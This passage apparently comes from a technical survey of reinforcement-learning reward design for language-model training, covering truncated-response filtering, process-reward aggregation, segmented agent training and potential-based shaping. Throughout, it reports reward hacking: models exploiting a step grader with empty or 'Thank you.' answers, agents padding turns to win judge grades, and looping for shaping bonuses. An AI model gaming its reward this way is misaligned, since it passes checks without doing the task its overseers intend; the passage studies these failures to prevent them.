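| PPO with actor-only filtering | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

Actor-only filtering by itself did worse than no filtering on AIME24, so the case for filtering the actor is weaker than the case against filtering the critic.

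### The same choice without a critic

GRPO has no critic, but the trainer still has to decide whether unfinished responses count towards the group's average. Take a group of eight in which two responses are right, two are wrong and four are unfinished. The advantages are:

| Treatment of unfinished responses | Right | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as failures | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
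| Count in the average, drop from the update | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Drop from both | +1 | −1 | 0 |

If the trainer drops unfinished responses from both the group's average and the update, the advantages of the finished responses sum to zero, so finishing gets no net advantage. If it drops them only from the update, the finished responses have a combined advantage of about +2.3, which makes finishing more likely. This second method is the counterpart of actor-only filtering. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) uses it for research agents that reach a limit on tokens or turns. Such attempts receive a negative reward that counts in the group's average, but they have no direct effect on the update.

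*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) had compared all three treatments more than a year before EasyPPO, using a 7-billion-parameter model and a cap of about 8,000 tokens (8K). It splits the expected score on each prompt into the same two factors:

score = probability of finishing × accuracy when finished

When the trainer dropped unfinished responses from both the average and the update, accuracy on finished responses rose, but the share of unfinished responses grew steadily and overall accuracy fell. The researchers described this as "a form of reward hacking". Counting unfinished responses in the average but not in the update gave results between those of the other two treatments.

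Scoring unfinished responses as failures can raise overall accuracy without improving reasoning. In a related Skywork run, about 40 per cent of responses hit the length cap at the start of training. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose while accuracy on finished responses fell sharply, because the model was mainly learning to finish in time. After this stage, the model's accuracy on AIME24 with a 32K limit was about the same as before training, even though its average response had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400.

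In the comparison of the three treatments, all the models reached the same accuracy when given 32K tokens. The model's gain on finished responses did not reflect an improvement at mathematics, and the Skywork researchers chose to score unfinished responses as failures.

### Why studies of filtering disagree

Other groups reached different conclusions. Shang, Liu and colleagues (*rStar2-Agent*, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems using Python. Liu, Yang and colleagues (*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in stages with increasing caps, and compared training with and without filtering at each stage. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, 2025) tested common training techniques in a single software framework. Li, Huang and colleagues (*Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, 2026) studied models that write code.

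| Study | Setting | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1* | Mathematics, 8K cap | No gain at 32K; more unfinished responses when dropped from both |
| Shang and colleagues | Mathematics with Python | No gain; more responses over the cap |
| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | Mathematics, 8K to 32K | Clear gain at 8K, smaller at 16K, almost none at 24K, a loss at 32K |
| *Tricks or Traps?* | Mathematics, 8K to 20K | Clear gain at 8K, little at 20K |
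| Li and colleagues | Code | Fast early gains, then a rapid decline |

This is partly because different caps cut off different kinds of response. At the start of the 8K stage in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, about 30 per cent of responses exceeded the cap. If many of those were sound, scoring them as failures would have penalised good reasoning. *Tricks or Traps?* found that a 20K cap mostly cut off responses that repeated themselves or never ended, whereas an 8K cap cut off more that were long but coherent. Filtering out truncated responses therefore protects useful reasoning when the cap is tight, but with a loose cap it mostly spares repetitive or endless responses from a penalty.

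Shang and colleagues suspect that repetition explains their result, because without a penalty the model had no reason to stop repeating itself. After they went back to negative rewards, the share of overlong responses sometimes jumped but soon came down again. *Tricks or Traps?* found that filtering reduced the repetitive share of unfinished responses. Both findings can hold, because the first measures how many responses run too long and the second measures how many of the unfinished ones are repetitive. Suppose 10 of 100 responses are unfinished and 6 of those are repetitive, and that after filtering 20 are unfinished and 8 of those are repetitive. The repetitive share has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent, although the number of unfinished responses and the number of repetitive ones among them have both risen.

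In the 32K stage of *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, the model trained without filtering scored 71.4 on AIME24, compared with 70.2 for the model trained with it. Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 from sampling alone, so the gap could easily be chance. The model trained without filtering had a larger lead on LiveCodeBench v6, a coding benchmark, where it scored 48.0 compared with 45.1. That lead persisted when both models could write up to 64K tokens, which is evidence against the idea that filtering prepares a model for longer responses.

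The cap alone cannot explain the different results, because Skywork found no benefit at 8K while two other studies did. The three studies used different starting models and training data. "Filtering" can also mean either of the two treatments in the GRPO example, so a study that doesn't specify which one it used is hard to compare with the rest.

Li and colleagues tried a compromise called conditional masking, which drops an unfinished response from the update only if it contains no wrong answer, its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, and a random draw selects it. Dropped responses still count in the group's average. The model performed better at the end of training than with either full filtering or none, and training was more stable. But selecting just 30 per cent of the eligible responses made outputs grow about as fast as filtering all of them, so even partial filtering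 removes much of the pressure to be brief. The repetition test can also miss a response that repeats itself without exactly matching the previous 128 tokens.

### Telling an exploited rule from a lost signal

Filtering can also fail by leaving too little to learn from. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which a widely recommended setting dropped all unfinished responses. Many of the model's responses were long for good reasons and hit the cap, so the setting discarded most of each batch. The few that remained in each group often had identical scores, so their advantages were zero. Reward stopped improving, and nothing in the training loss showed why.

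Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, call a group of responses with identical scores degenerate. Filtering out unfinished responses can make such groups much more common. If each finished response has an even chance of being right, a group with eight finished responses is degenerate less than 1 per cent of the time. A group with two is degenerate half the time, and a group with one always is.

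Even if unfinished responses are scored as failures, a group's scores can all be the same, since all eight responses may hit the cap. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* therefore recommends recording the share of groups whose accuracy scores differ, because neither the average reward nor the share of unfinished responses measures how much the model can learn from a batch. If the trainer filters, the useful figure is the share of groups whose scores still differ afterwards.

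In Verma's run the model gained nothing from the rule, while in the EasyPPO and Skywork runs the score the rule singled out went up. When training exploits the rule, updates continue and accuracy on finished responses rises as the finishing rate falls, whereas when the signal is lost, many groups are degenerate and reward stays flat.

These cases also need different remedies. Verma raised the cap so that good long responses could finish. If a model were exploiting the scoring rule, a higher cap would help only for a while, because a model trained on the conditional score still has no direct incentive to stay under the new cap. Counting unfinished responses in the baseline restores that incentive, but it cannot create differences in a group where every response has failed.

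## Adding up rewards over steps and segments

A single score at the end of a long response shows whether it succeeded, but not which step went wrong. Some trainers therefore score the steps as well. In mathematics, they often use a process reward model, a second neural network that scores each step of the reasoning. The trainer must then combine these scores into a return, and the rule for combining them affects how many steps the model learns to write.

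### Sum, mean and minimum

Suppose a sound step gets a grade of 0.9 and a faulty one gets 0.1. Four responses then score as follows:

| Response | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sound steps | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 20 sound steps | 18 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 5 steps, one faulty | 3.7 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
| 20 steps, one faulty | 17.2 | 0.86 | 0.1 |

Under the sum, a 20-step response with an error scores almost four times as much as a flawless 5-step response. This creates the same incentive to linger as giving a robot points for every step it operates. The mean removes that incentive, but padding can still make an error count for less: adding 15 sound steps to a 5-step response with an error raises its score from 0.74 to 0.86. Under the minimum, an extra step can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

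The minimum has a different weakness, which is that it depends on a single grade. If the grader wrongly gives 0.1 to one step of a flawless solution, the whole solution scores 0.1, the same as one in which every step is wrong. This is more likely to happen in longer solutions. If the grader misjudges 5 per cent of sound steps at random, a flawless 5-step solution has a 77 per cent chance of avoiding any mistaken grade, and a flawless 20-step solution only 36 per cent. The minimum therefore favours short responses, even when the problem needs a long one. A designer can also reward only the change in progress at each step, but that method has its own difficulties.

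### Training on the worst step

When researchers use a process reward model to choose among finished answers, they usually rank each answer by its worst step. In training, the usual practice is to add the grades up. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this mismatch is the main reason why models learn to exploit such graders. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. If w is the worst step and r_w its grade, the return from step t onwards is

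G = r_w, if t is w or earlier

G = 0, if t is later than w

The steps before w share its grade because they led to it. The steps after w get nothing because they cannot change the minimum.

One of their training examples is a nine-step response to a problem about complex numbers. The model thinks about the problem in the first three steps and works on the solution in the other six. These are the grades, with the returns before the trainer subtracts a baseline:

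| Step | Grade | Return under the sum | Return under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

The sum makes the three thinking steps more likely and every solution step less likely, including step 4, which had a good grade. A model trained on such returns learns to think about problems without solving them, as Cheng and colleagues observed. Under the minimum, no step in this failed response becomes more likely.

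PURE uses a smooth version of the rule so that the rest of the training code can stay the same. It multiplies each grade by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ / T)

As T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst step. With T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the first five steps of the example get about −0.66 each, the next two about −0.58 each, and the last two almost zero.

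The argument for stability is that the minimum has a fixed range, while the range of the sum widens with every step. If grades lie between −1 and 1, the sum over 20 steps can be anywhere from −20 to 20, but the minimum stays between −1 and 1 however long the response is. The model therefore cannot get an ever larger return by writing more.

The experiments support the minimum over the sum. With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training on the sum collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. Training on the minimum with the same grader gave a best saved version that averaged 49.3. Training on correct final answers alone gave a similar result, 48.3, but needed about three times as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. Training on process grades plus correct answers for a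 tenth of the problems did best, at 53.3. Nearly all of its lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and the other two methods scored 60.0. On the remaining four, the three methods' averages are within a point of each other.

Taking the minimum delayed exploitation of the grader but did not prevent it. In the run with process grades alone, the process score rose from about step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in every run of this kind. The model had learned to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The grader reads from left to right, so it gave these harmless openings a high grade with no information about whether anything followed. The minimum does not penalize such responses, because deleting a step can never lower it. Checking some of the final answers helps, since an empty response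 fails the check.

A poorly chosen baseline can also bring the number of steps back into the score. An earlier version of PURE subtracted the other responses' average grade per step from every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two responses each have a process return of 0.6. The first step of a 2-step response then gets 0.6 − (2 × 0.1) = 0.4, and the first step of a 10-step response gets 0.6 − (10 × 0.1) = −0.4. With this baseline, the model eventually wrote its whole answer as one very long step. The final version of PURE subtracts the same amount from the return at every token, however many steps the response has.

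### When process reward rises and outcome reward falls

An agent can learn to take too many steps even if the trainer never adds up the step grades. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. Its tasks were to select shots, put them in order, trim them and, in a task called Fine Cut, add sound and transitions. The finished edit receives an outcome score between 0 and 1. A judge model also grades each turn as +1, 0 or −1, and the trainer averages three such judgments. The advantage of turn t is

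A = A_outcome + λ · A_process

where λ is the weight of the process reward. A_process compares the grade of turn t with the grades of turn t in other attempts at the same task. These comparisons average zero at each turn number, so an attempt gains nothing just by having more turns.

With λ fixed at 0.5, the process reward kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after update 30 of 50. On the validation tasks, the model averaged 82 turns and 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 45 turns and 52 calls for a model trained on the outcome reward alone. It often ran out of budget while still gathering evidence, without committing to a final edit.

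The judge's instructions may explain why. A turn could earn +1 for uncovering relevant information, and the grade did not depend on how much of the budget was left. The repetition penalty applied only when the agent ran the same command and got the same result three turns in a row, so slightly different checks were not penalized for repetition.

Zhao and colleagues then kept λ at 0.5 up to update 20 and reduced it to zero by update 30. At update u between those points, the weight is

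λ = 0.5 · (1 − (u − 20) / 10)³

so that it has already fallen to 0.0625 by update 25. The validation results were:

| Training | Fine Cut score | Overall score | Attempts out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Process weight fixed | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Process weight decaying | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

Nearly all the benefit over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut. On the other three tasks, the model trained with the decaying weight averaged 0.568 and the outcome-only model averaged 0.559. Fine Cut has the longest attempts, and the untrained model's attempts at it mixed good and bad turns much more than its attempts at the other tasks. Grading each turn may therefore help more on Fine Cut than giving all turns a single shared advantage.

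The researchers chose the decay period after seeing when the fixed-weight run began to decline, and they trained each version only once. The result is good evidence that process grades can help early in training and do harm later, but it doesn't show that updates 20 to 30 are the right decay period for other tasks. In a new task, a designer would have to track the outcome reward separately from the process grades and lower the weight on the grades when the two diverge.

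### Learning values without a sum

PURE calculates its returns from complete responses. Algorithms that bootstrap cannot wait for the end. Their target, r + γv(s′), relies on a convenient property of the discounted sum, known as the Bellman equation: the value of a state depends only on the next reward and the value of the next state. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, show that many other rules have a similar property. A rule qualifies if it can process the rewards one at a time, from the last to the first, while keeping a few running statistics. It needs a starting value for each statistic, an update for each reward, and a formula that turns the statistics into a score:

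| Rule | Start | Update for reward r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | s = 0 | s ← r + γs | s |
| Discounted minimum | m = ∞ | m ← min(r, γm) | m |
| Mean | n = 0, s = 0 | n ← n + 1, s ← s + r | s / n |
| Variance | n = 0, s = 0, q = 0 | n ← n + 1, s ← s + r, q ← q + r² | q / n − (s / n)² |

An agent that maximises the mean has to estimate two numbers for each state: the number of steps remaining and their total reward. The scheme also works for the maximum, the range and the product of growth factors. The product starts at 1 and matters when rewards compound.

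A rule can fit the scheme and still be unsafe to use. When the rule takes the minimum, discounting makes good rewards look worse the later they arrive. With γ = 0.99 and a grade of 0.9 at every step, a 20-step attempt has a discounted minimum of only 0.74, so the rule penalises length again. Setting γ to 1 solves this but loses the guarantee that the value estimates have a unique solution. Tang and colleagues prove that guarantee for updates that shrink the gap between any two estimates by a constant factor below 1. Discounting shrinks the gap in this way, whereas min(r, m) alone can leave it unchanged. The loss matters mainly in tasks that may never end, because in other tasks the values can be calculated by working back from the last step.

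An agent that picks the action with the highest mean reward from each state onward can end up with a lower mean over the whole attempt, because the best choice depends on earlier steps. Suppose one option leads to a single step worth 0.8 and another to three steps worth 0.7 each. Counting only future steps, the single step has the higher mean. But if the agent has already taken a step worth 0.1, the whole attempt averages 0.45 with the single step and 0.55 with the three. The sum does not have this problem, because past rewards add the same amount to every option.

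When rewards are random, the minimum of the expected rewards can differ from the expected minimum. Suppose the first step is worth 0.5 and the second is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. The minimum of the two expected rewards is 0.5, but the expected minimum is 0.25, because the minimum is 0 in half of all attempts and 0.5 in the rest. An algorithm that averages each step's reward before taking the minimum therefore optimises the wrong quantity. With a sum, the order makes no difference. Tang and colleagues extend their equations to random environments but leave a full study of this mismatch to later work.

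Their experiments show how much the aggregation rule alone can change behaviour. In Lunar Lander, a simulated craft has to land smoothly, and every run used the same rewards. Agents that maximised the discounted sum learned a balanced descent, and those that maximised the minimum reward came down more cautiously. Agents that maximised the largest single reward fired their engines aggressively and risked crashing. When the researchers subtracted the variance from the sum, the craft stayed in the air until the mission ended. A good landing brings a large positive reward and a crash brings a large negative one, so the agent could keep the variance down by avoiding both.

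### Cutting one attempt into segments

A language-model agent can work for so long that its history no longer fits into its context, the amount of text it can process at once. One solution is to replace the history with a summary and let the agent continue from there. This splits the attempt into segments, and training treats each segment as a separate sample. Only the last segment contains an answer, so training also requires a way to score the others.

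*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that search the web. When the history approaches the context limit, a separate model writes a summary, and the agent resumes with only the question and the summary. An attempt with K summaries has K + 1 segments. The training method, ReSum-GRPO, scores the final answer as 1 or 0, compares that score with those of the other attempts in the group, and gives the resulting advantage to every segment of the attempt. An early search that found the crucial evidence therefore gets credit for the answer.

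Attempts with more segments then appear more often in the update. Take four attempts that score 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, which add up to zero. If one of the failures has five segments and each of the other attempts has one, the total over all segments is

1 + 1 − 1 − 5 = −4

This applies to ReSum-GRPO as Wu and colleagues write it, because the formula averages over all the segments in a group. The group has eight segments, so the long failure accounts for five eighths of the update instead of a quarter. Failures will often get the extra weight. When the researchers examined one agent on a difficult search benchmark, its successful attempts mostly fitted into 32,000 tokens, while its failures often exceeded that length.

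The five penalties in a long failure's total of −4 fall on different actions, so the total overstates the penalty on any one of them. Suppose an early decision, which belongs to a single segment, leads the agent to fail after five segments instead of one. If the attempt fails in one segment, the group has four segments and the decision receives −1/4. If it fails in five, the decision receives −1/8, half the penalty for the short failure, and the other penalties go to later actions.

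The result depends on what the trainer divides by:

| Divisor | Push on the decision, failure in one segment | Push on the decision, failure in five segments | Group total with five segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments in the group | −1/4 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| Segments in each attempt, then attempts | −1/4 | −1/20 | 0 |
| Attempts in the group | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1 |

Giving every attempt equal weight brings the group total to zero, but it further reduces the penalty on a decision that leads to a long failure. Dividing by the number of attempts keeps that penalty the same however many segments follow. Like subtracting a baseline, the total of −1 does not bias the update on average, but it makes updates larger and noisier for groups with many long attempts.

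None of the studies of segmented training discussed here shows an agent learning to exploit this weighting. In ReSum, the system decides when to summarise, so an agent could add segments only by filling its context. The method also worked well despite the uneven weights. With a 30-billion-parameter agent, ReSum-GRPO scored 33.3 per cent on a Chinese search benchmark, compared with 29.3 per cent for an agent trained with ordinary GRPO that used summaries only during testing. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, both scored 48.5 per cent.

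*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to reproduce research papers, uses a different formula. It averages the baseline over all segments instead of all attempts, so the advantages always add up to zero. The formula gives every attempt the same number of segments, which makes the two baselines equal, but with unequal numbers they would differ. If each segment in the example carried its attempt's score, the baseline would drop from 0.5 to 0.25 when the failure splits into five. Each failed segment would then receive a penalty of 0.25 instead of 0.5, so making the advantages add up to zero is no safeguard here either.

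### Training the summary itself

When the agent writes its own summaries, weights within an attempt matter too. A summary is short but determines what the agent knows from then on. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) points out that if summaries make up 10 per cent of the tokens, they receive only about 10 per cent of the training signal, which it calls gradient dilution. If the agent fails because a summary left out a vital fact, the update falls mostly on the surrounding searches and reasoning rather than on the summary.

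FoldAct therefore calculates separate losses for summary tokens and for all other tokens, each with its own reward. A summary loses 0.2 points if the agent had no information to summarise, and gains 0.2 if the agent used it and went on to succeed. Designers should be careful about adding up such bonuses over an attempt, because the agent in FoldAct decides when to summarise, and five summaries in a successful attempt would earn 1.0 instead of the 0.2 for a single summary.

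The experiments do not show how much the separate losses contribute, because all the versions Shao and colleagues compared used them. They tested versions with and without another component, which keeps the agent's behaviour after a summary close to what it would have been with the full history. Without it, the model began to produce long repetitive text after about 50 steps, and training collapsed at step 173.

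### When more turns come from lost memory

Summaries also make reward seeking harder to diagnose. An agent that takes more and more turns during training may be prolonging its attempts because this raises its reward, or it may be repeating work that it has forgotten.

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how both happened during the development of an agent that carries out tasks in a Linux terminal. The agent's reward is the number of tests it passes divided by 20, however many tests the task has. Passing 10 of 20 tests earns 0.5, and passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. Every segment of an attempt receives this score. Each task gets one attempt and a critic provides the baseline, so there is no group average for a long attempt to distort.

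In one training run, the system requested summaries too long for the available context, and 98.3 per cent of full summaries failed. The system fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents then repeated work they had already done, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more attempts ran out of time. Penalising the agents for the extra turns would not have restored the missing history.

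In experiments with a smaller, 27-billion-parameter model, the researchers attributed growing turn counts to the reward, since prolonging an attempt could let the agent pass more tests. Adding a length penalty did not fix this, and in one variant attempts grew beyond 50 turns with no sign of levelling off. In the main run, which had no length penalty, the average doubled from about 10 turns to 21 and then stayed there while test results improved. These extra turns probably helped, but on the benchmark the finished agent averaged 94 turns per task, compared with 32 before reinforcement learning, and some of its failures were attempts that ran for hundreds of turns before timing out.

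The number of turns alone cannot separate these causes. Yang and colleagues recommend checking what the agent still remembers after each summary and whether it repeats work whose results it has lost. A designer could also repair the summaries and leave the reward unchanged. This should eliminate growth caused by lost memory but not growth caused by the reward.

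## Paying for progress without paying twice

A designer can measure the agent's progress and reward each advance instead of grading each step. This helps most when the task's own reward is rare. A robot that earns a point only for a finished assembly may make thousands of random movements without finishing one, and until it does, its rewards give it nothing to learn from. Researchers call extra rewards of this kind reward shaping. The agent trains on the task reward plus the shaping reward, but the designer still judges it by the task reward alone.

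### How paying for progress creates loops

If an agent earns 1 point for a step forward and loses nothing for a step back, it can earn 1 point per lap by stepping forward and back until the episode ends. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where a simulated bicycle had to stay upright and reach a goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The bicycle earned a reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

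Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions. Each move along the row loses 1 point, and reaching the goal from the last position earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal, a forward move earns 2 points, while a move back still loses 1. An agent then earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106 points by going straight to the goal from the first position, but 500 by going back and forth for 1,000 steps.

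Recent learning algorithms fall into the same loop. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents on DoorKey-8x8, a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. When events such as pick-ups earned a fixed bonus every time, the agents in all 20 training runs learned to drop the key and pick it up again, about 297 times per episode out of a possible 320.

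### Paying the difference in potential

The remedy is to charge for moving back what the agent earned for moving forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. A move from s to s′ then pays an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

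In Klassen's row, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and there is no discounting. A forward move still earns 3 − 1 = 2 points, but a backward move now loses 3 + 1 = 4. A lap therefore loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added shaping.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))

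Here γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only the two ends remain, so the sum telescopes. After T steps, the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero. Shaping then adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every policy that starts in s₀. This leaves their ranking unchanged, so the best policies with shaping are also the best without it, as the theorem guarantees. Klassen points out that shaping shifts the value of every policy in a given state by the same amount, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, no other kind of shaping reward for single moves is guaranteed to preserve the best policies, apart from trivial changes such as rescaling the task reward.

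The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly an agent finds it. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the agent's initial value estimates. The resulting estimates can be a poor starting point. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true value of each state as its potential, seemingly the best possible guidance. On a 25-by-25 grid, agents whose value estimates started at zero learned quickly, but those starting at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

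Under the theorem, single steps in a loop can still earn shaping reward, although no policy can raise its total return by looping. For example, an undiscounted loop through potentials of 0, 3 and 6 gives shaping rewards of 3, 3 and −6. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects some accounts that claim a loop earns no shaping reward.

With discounting, an agent can earn shaping reward even by returning to where it started. For example, an agent 10 steps from its goal, with γ = 0.99 and a potential equal to minus the distance, earns (1 − 0.99²) × 10 = 0.199 points of shaping reward by stepping away and coming back. But the two-step delay reduces the shaping reward it collects on the way to the goal from 10 to 9.801, so the total is 10 either way.

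Discounting can also make the shaping reward for a step forward negative. At a potential of 100, again with γ = 0.99, a move has to raise the potential by more than about 1.01 to earn a positive shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko show that no continuous potential avoids errors of this kind entirely. These errors don't change which policy is best, but they can mislead an agent that has just begun to learn.

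### What is left over when an episode ends

When an episode stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not shrink to zero. It depends on where the agent stops, which the agent's actions influence, so shaping can now change which policy is best. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals, each one step from a starting state with a potential of zero:

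| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 100 |
| Potential | 1,000 | 10 |
| Shaped reward, γ = 0.99 | 990 | 109.9 |
| Shaped reward with zero potential at the end | 0 | 100 |

Goal 2 is the better choice, but shaping makes goal 1 more attractive for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move. That doesn't fix the problem, because the leftover term then depends on the potential of the state before the goal.

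Setting Φ(s_N) to zero wherever an episode stops fixes the problem. The last move then subtracts whatever potential the agent had built up, as the bottom row of the table shows. This applies whether the episode ends at a goal or at a step limit. A state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it without the episode ending.

Bahrpeyma notes that this condition is not part of the 1999 theorem and that a potential learned during training won't automatically satisfy it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which improves its potential throughout training, also requires zero potential in all terminal states.

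Trainers who use partial-episode bootstrapping are an exception. Their target at a time limit already includes an estimate of the shaped value that follows, which is lower than the unshaped value by Φ(s′), and this cancels the leftover term. Setting the final potential to zero as well would make the target too low by γΦ(s′).

The repair reduces the guidance that shaping gives. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) considers a task that gives reward only at the goal. With zero potential at the end, every attempt that misses the goal has the same return, −Φ(s₀), whether it stopped beside the goal or never moved. GRPO with one score per attempt loses all the guidance, because every attempt in a group starts from the same state. Shaping therefore adds the same number to every score, and subtracting the group's mean removes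 it.

Algorithms that learn from individual steps still receive some guidance, but the last step can mislead them. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the state next to it has a potential of 5. The successful move earns 1 − 5 = −4, so an agent whose value estimates start at zero will at first learn to avoid it. Müller and Kudenko show that the potentials in such a task must lie between 0 and 1 to prevent this while still discouraging wrong endings.

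Cipollone and colleagues avoid the loss by training two learners on the same experience. The first chooses the actions and is trained using shaping with nonzero potentials at the end of an episode. The second is trained only on the task rewards and supplies the final policy. Cipollone and colleagues prove that the second learner converges to the best policy for the original task, provided its algorithm can learn from another policy's actions. PPO and GRPO are designed to learn mainly from their own recent attempts, so the method does not directly apply to them.

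### Charging for the reset

Zero potential at the end is the right rule when each episode's return stands alone. If reward keeps accumulating across resets, the designer also has to account for the move back to the start. Without discounting, a trip from s₀ to s pays Φ(s) − Φ(s₀). If the reset then returns the agent to s₀ and nobody charges for it, n trips pay

n(Φ(s) − Φ(s₀))

The reset now moves the agent backward without a penalty, like the steps that let the bicycle circle. Treating the reset as an ordinary move from the current state s to the start state s₀ gives it a shaping reward of Φ(s₀) − Φ(s), so the shaping rewards from each trip and its reset add up to zero. With discounting, a one-step reset has a shaping reward of γΦ(s₀) − Φ(s), and the shaping rewards telescope over the agent's whole history as if it were a single episode. Linked investment returns telescope similarly, but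 by multiplying growth factors instead of adding differences.

For the shelving robot, the natural potential is the number of items on the shelves. Each item the robot puts away raises it by 1, so its ordinary points already pay for progress. A reset that puts five shelved items back within reach lowers the potential by 5 and should cost 5 points:

| | Stay | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Points per cycle | 13 | 5 |
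| Charge for the reset | −5 | −5 |
| Net points per cycle | 8 | 0 |
| Net points in 33 steps | 24 | 0 |

The net points equal the number of items added to the shelves. If a reset brought new items instead, the potential would not change, so Harvest would keep its 55 points. The potential therefore supplies the information that was missing from the rewards.

Setting the final potential to zero would have a different effect here. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and every episode starts 10 steps away, each episode earns 10 points of shaping reward wherever it stops. An agent that counts reward across resets would then gain by ending episodes as often as possible.

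The deduction for a reset covers only what the potential measures. If a reset also recharges the robot's battery and the potential ignores the battery, the robot can still gain from unnecessary resets. Resets also take up the time of the person who carries them out, which requires a separate penalty.

### When a limited reward still displaces the task

Penalizing resets limits the reward an agent can gain from them, but the agent may still fail to learn the task. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) reports a test in which this happened. The prediction and analysis were publicly fixed before any results existed.

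The agents learned DoorKey-8x8 with PPO. Besides the task reward, they received an intrinsic reward, which depends on the agent's internal state. They had four needs, one each for seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door. Each need h lies between 0 and 1 and starts every episode at 0.5. Together they form a drive

V = Σ wₖhₖ²

and each step pays the amount by which V falls. If V rises, the agent loses reward. An automated search had chosen the weights w, all of them positive, along with how much each event relieves its need and how fast the needs grow back.

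This is close to potential-based shaping with Φ = −V, but it leaves out the discount factor and does not fix the potential at the end of the episode, so it isn't guaranteed to keep the best policy the same. The undiscounted rewards still telescope to the starting drive minus the final drive, so no episode's total can exceed the starting drive of 0.6396. Metoyer proves that the same limit holds with discounting.

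Metoyer then trained agents with an extra action that set all four needs to zero and carried no penalty. Using it once at the start of an episode yields the entire 0.6396. Further uses add very little, because only the need for new views grows back. Using it again ten steps later yields less than 0.001.

There were 20 training runs in each condition. Mean area is the success rate averaged over the whole of training, on a scale from 0 to 1:

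| | Without the reset action | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean area | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Runs that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Mean intrinsic return per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |

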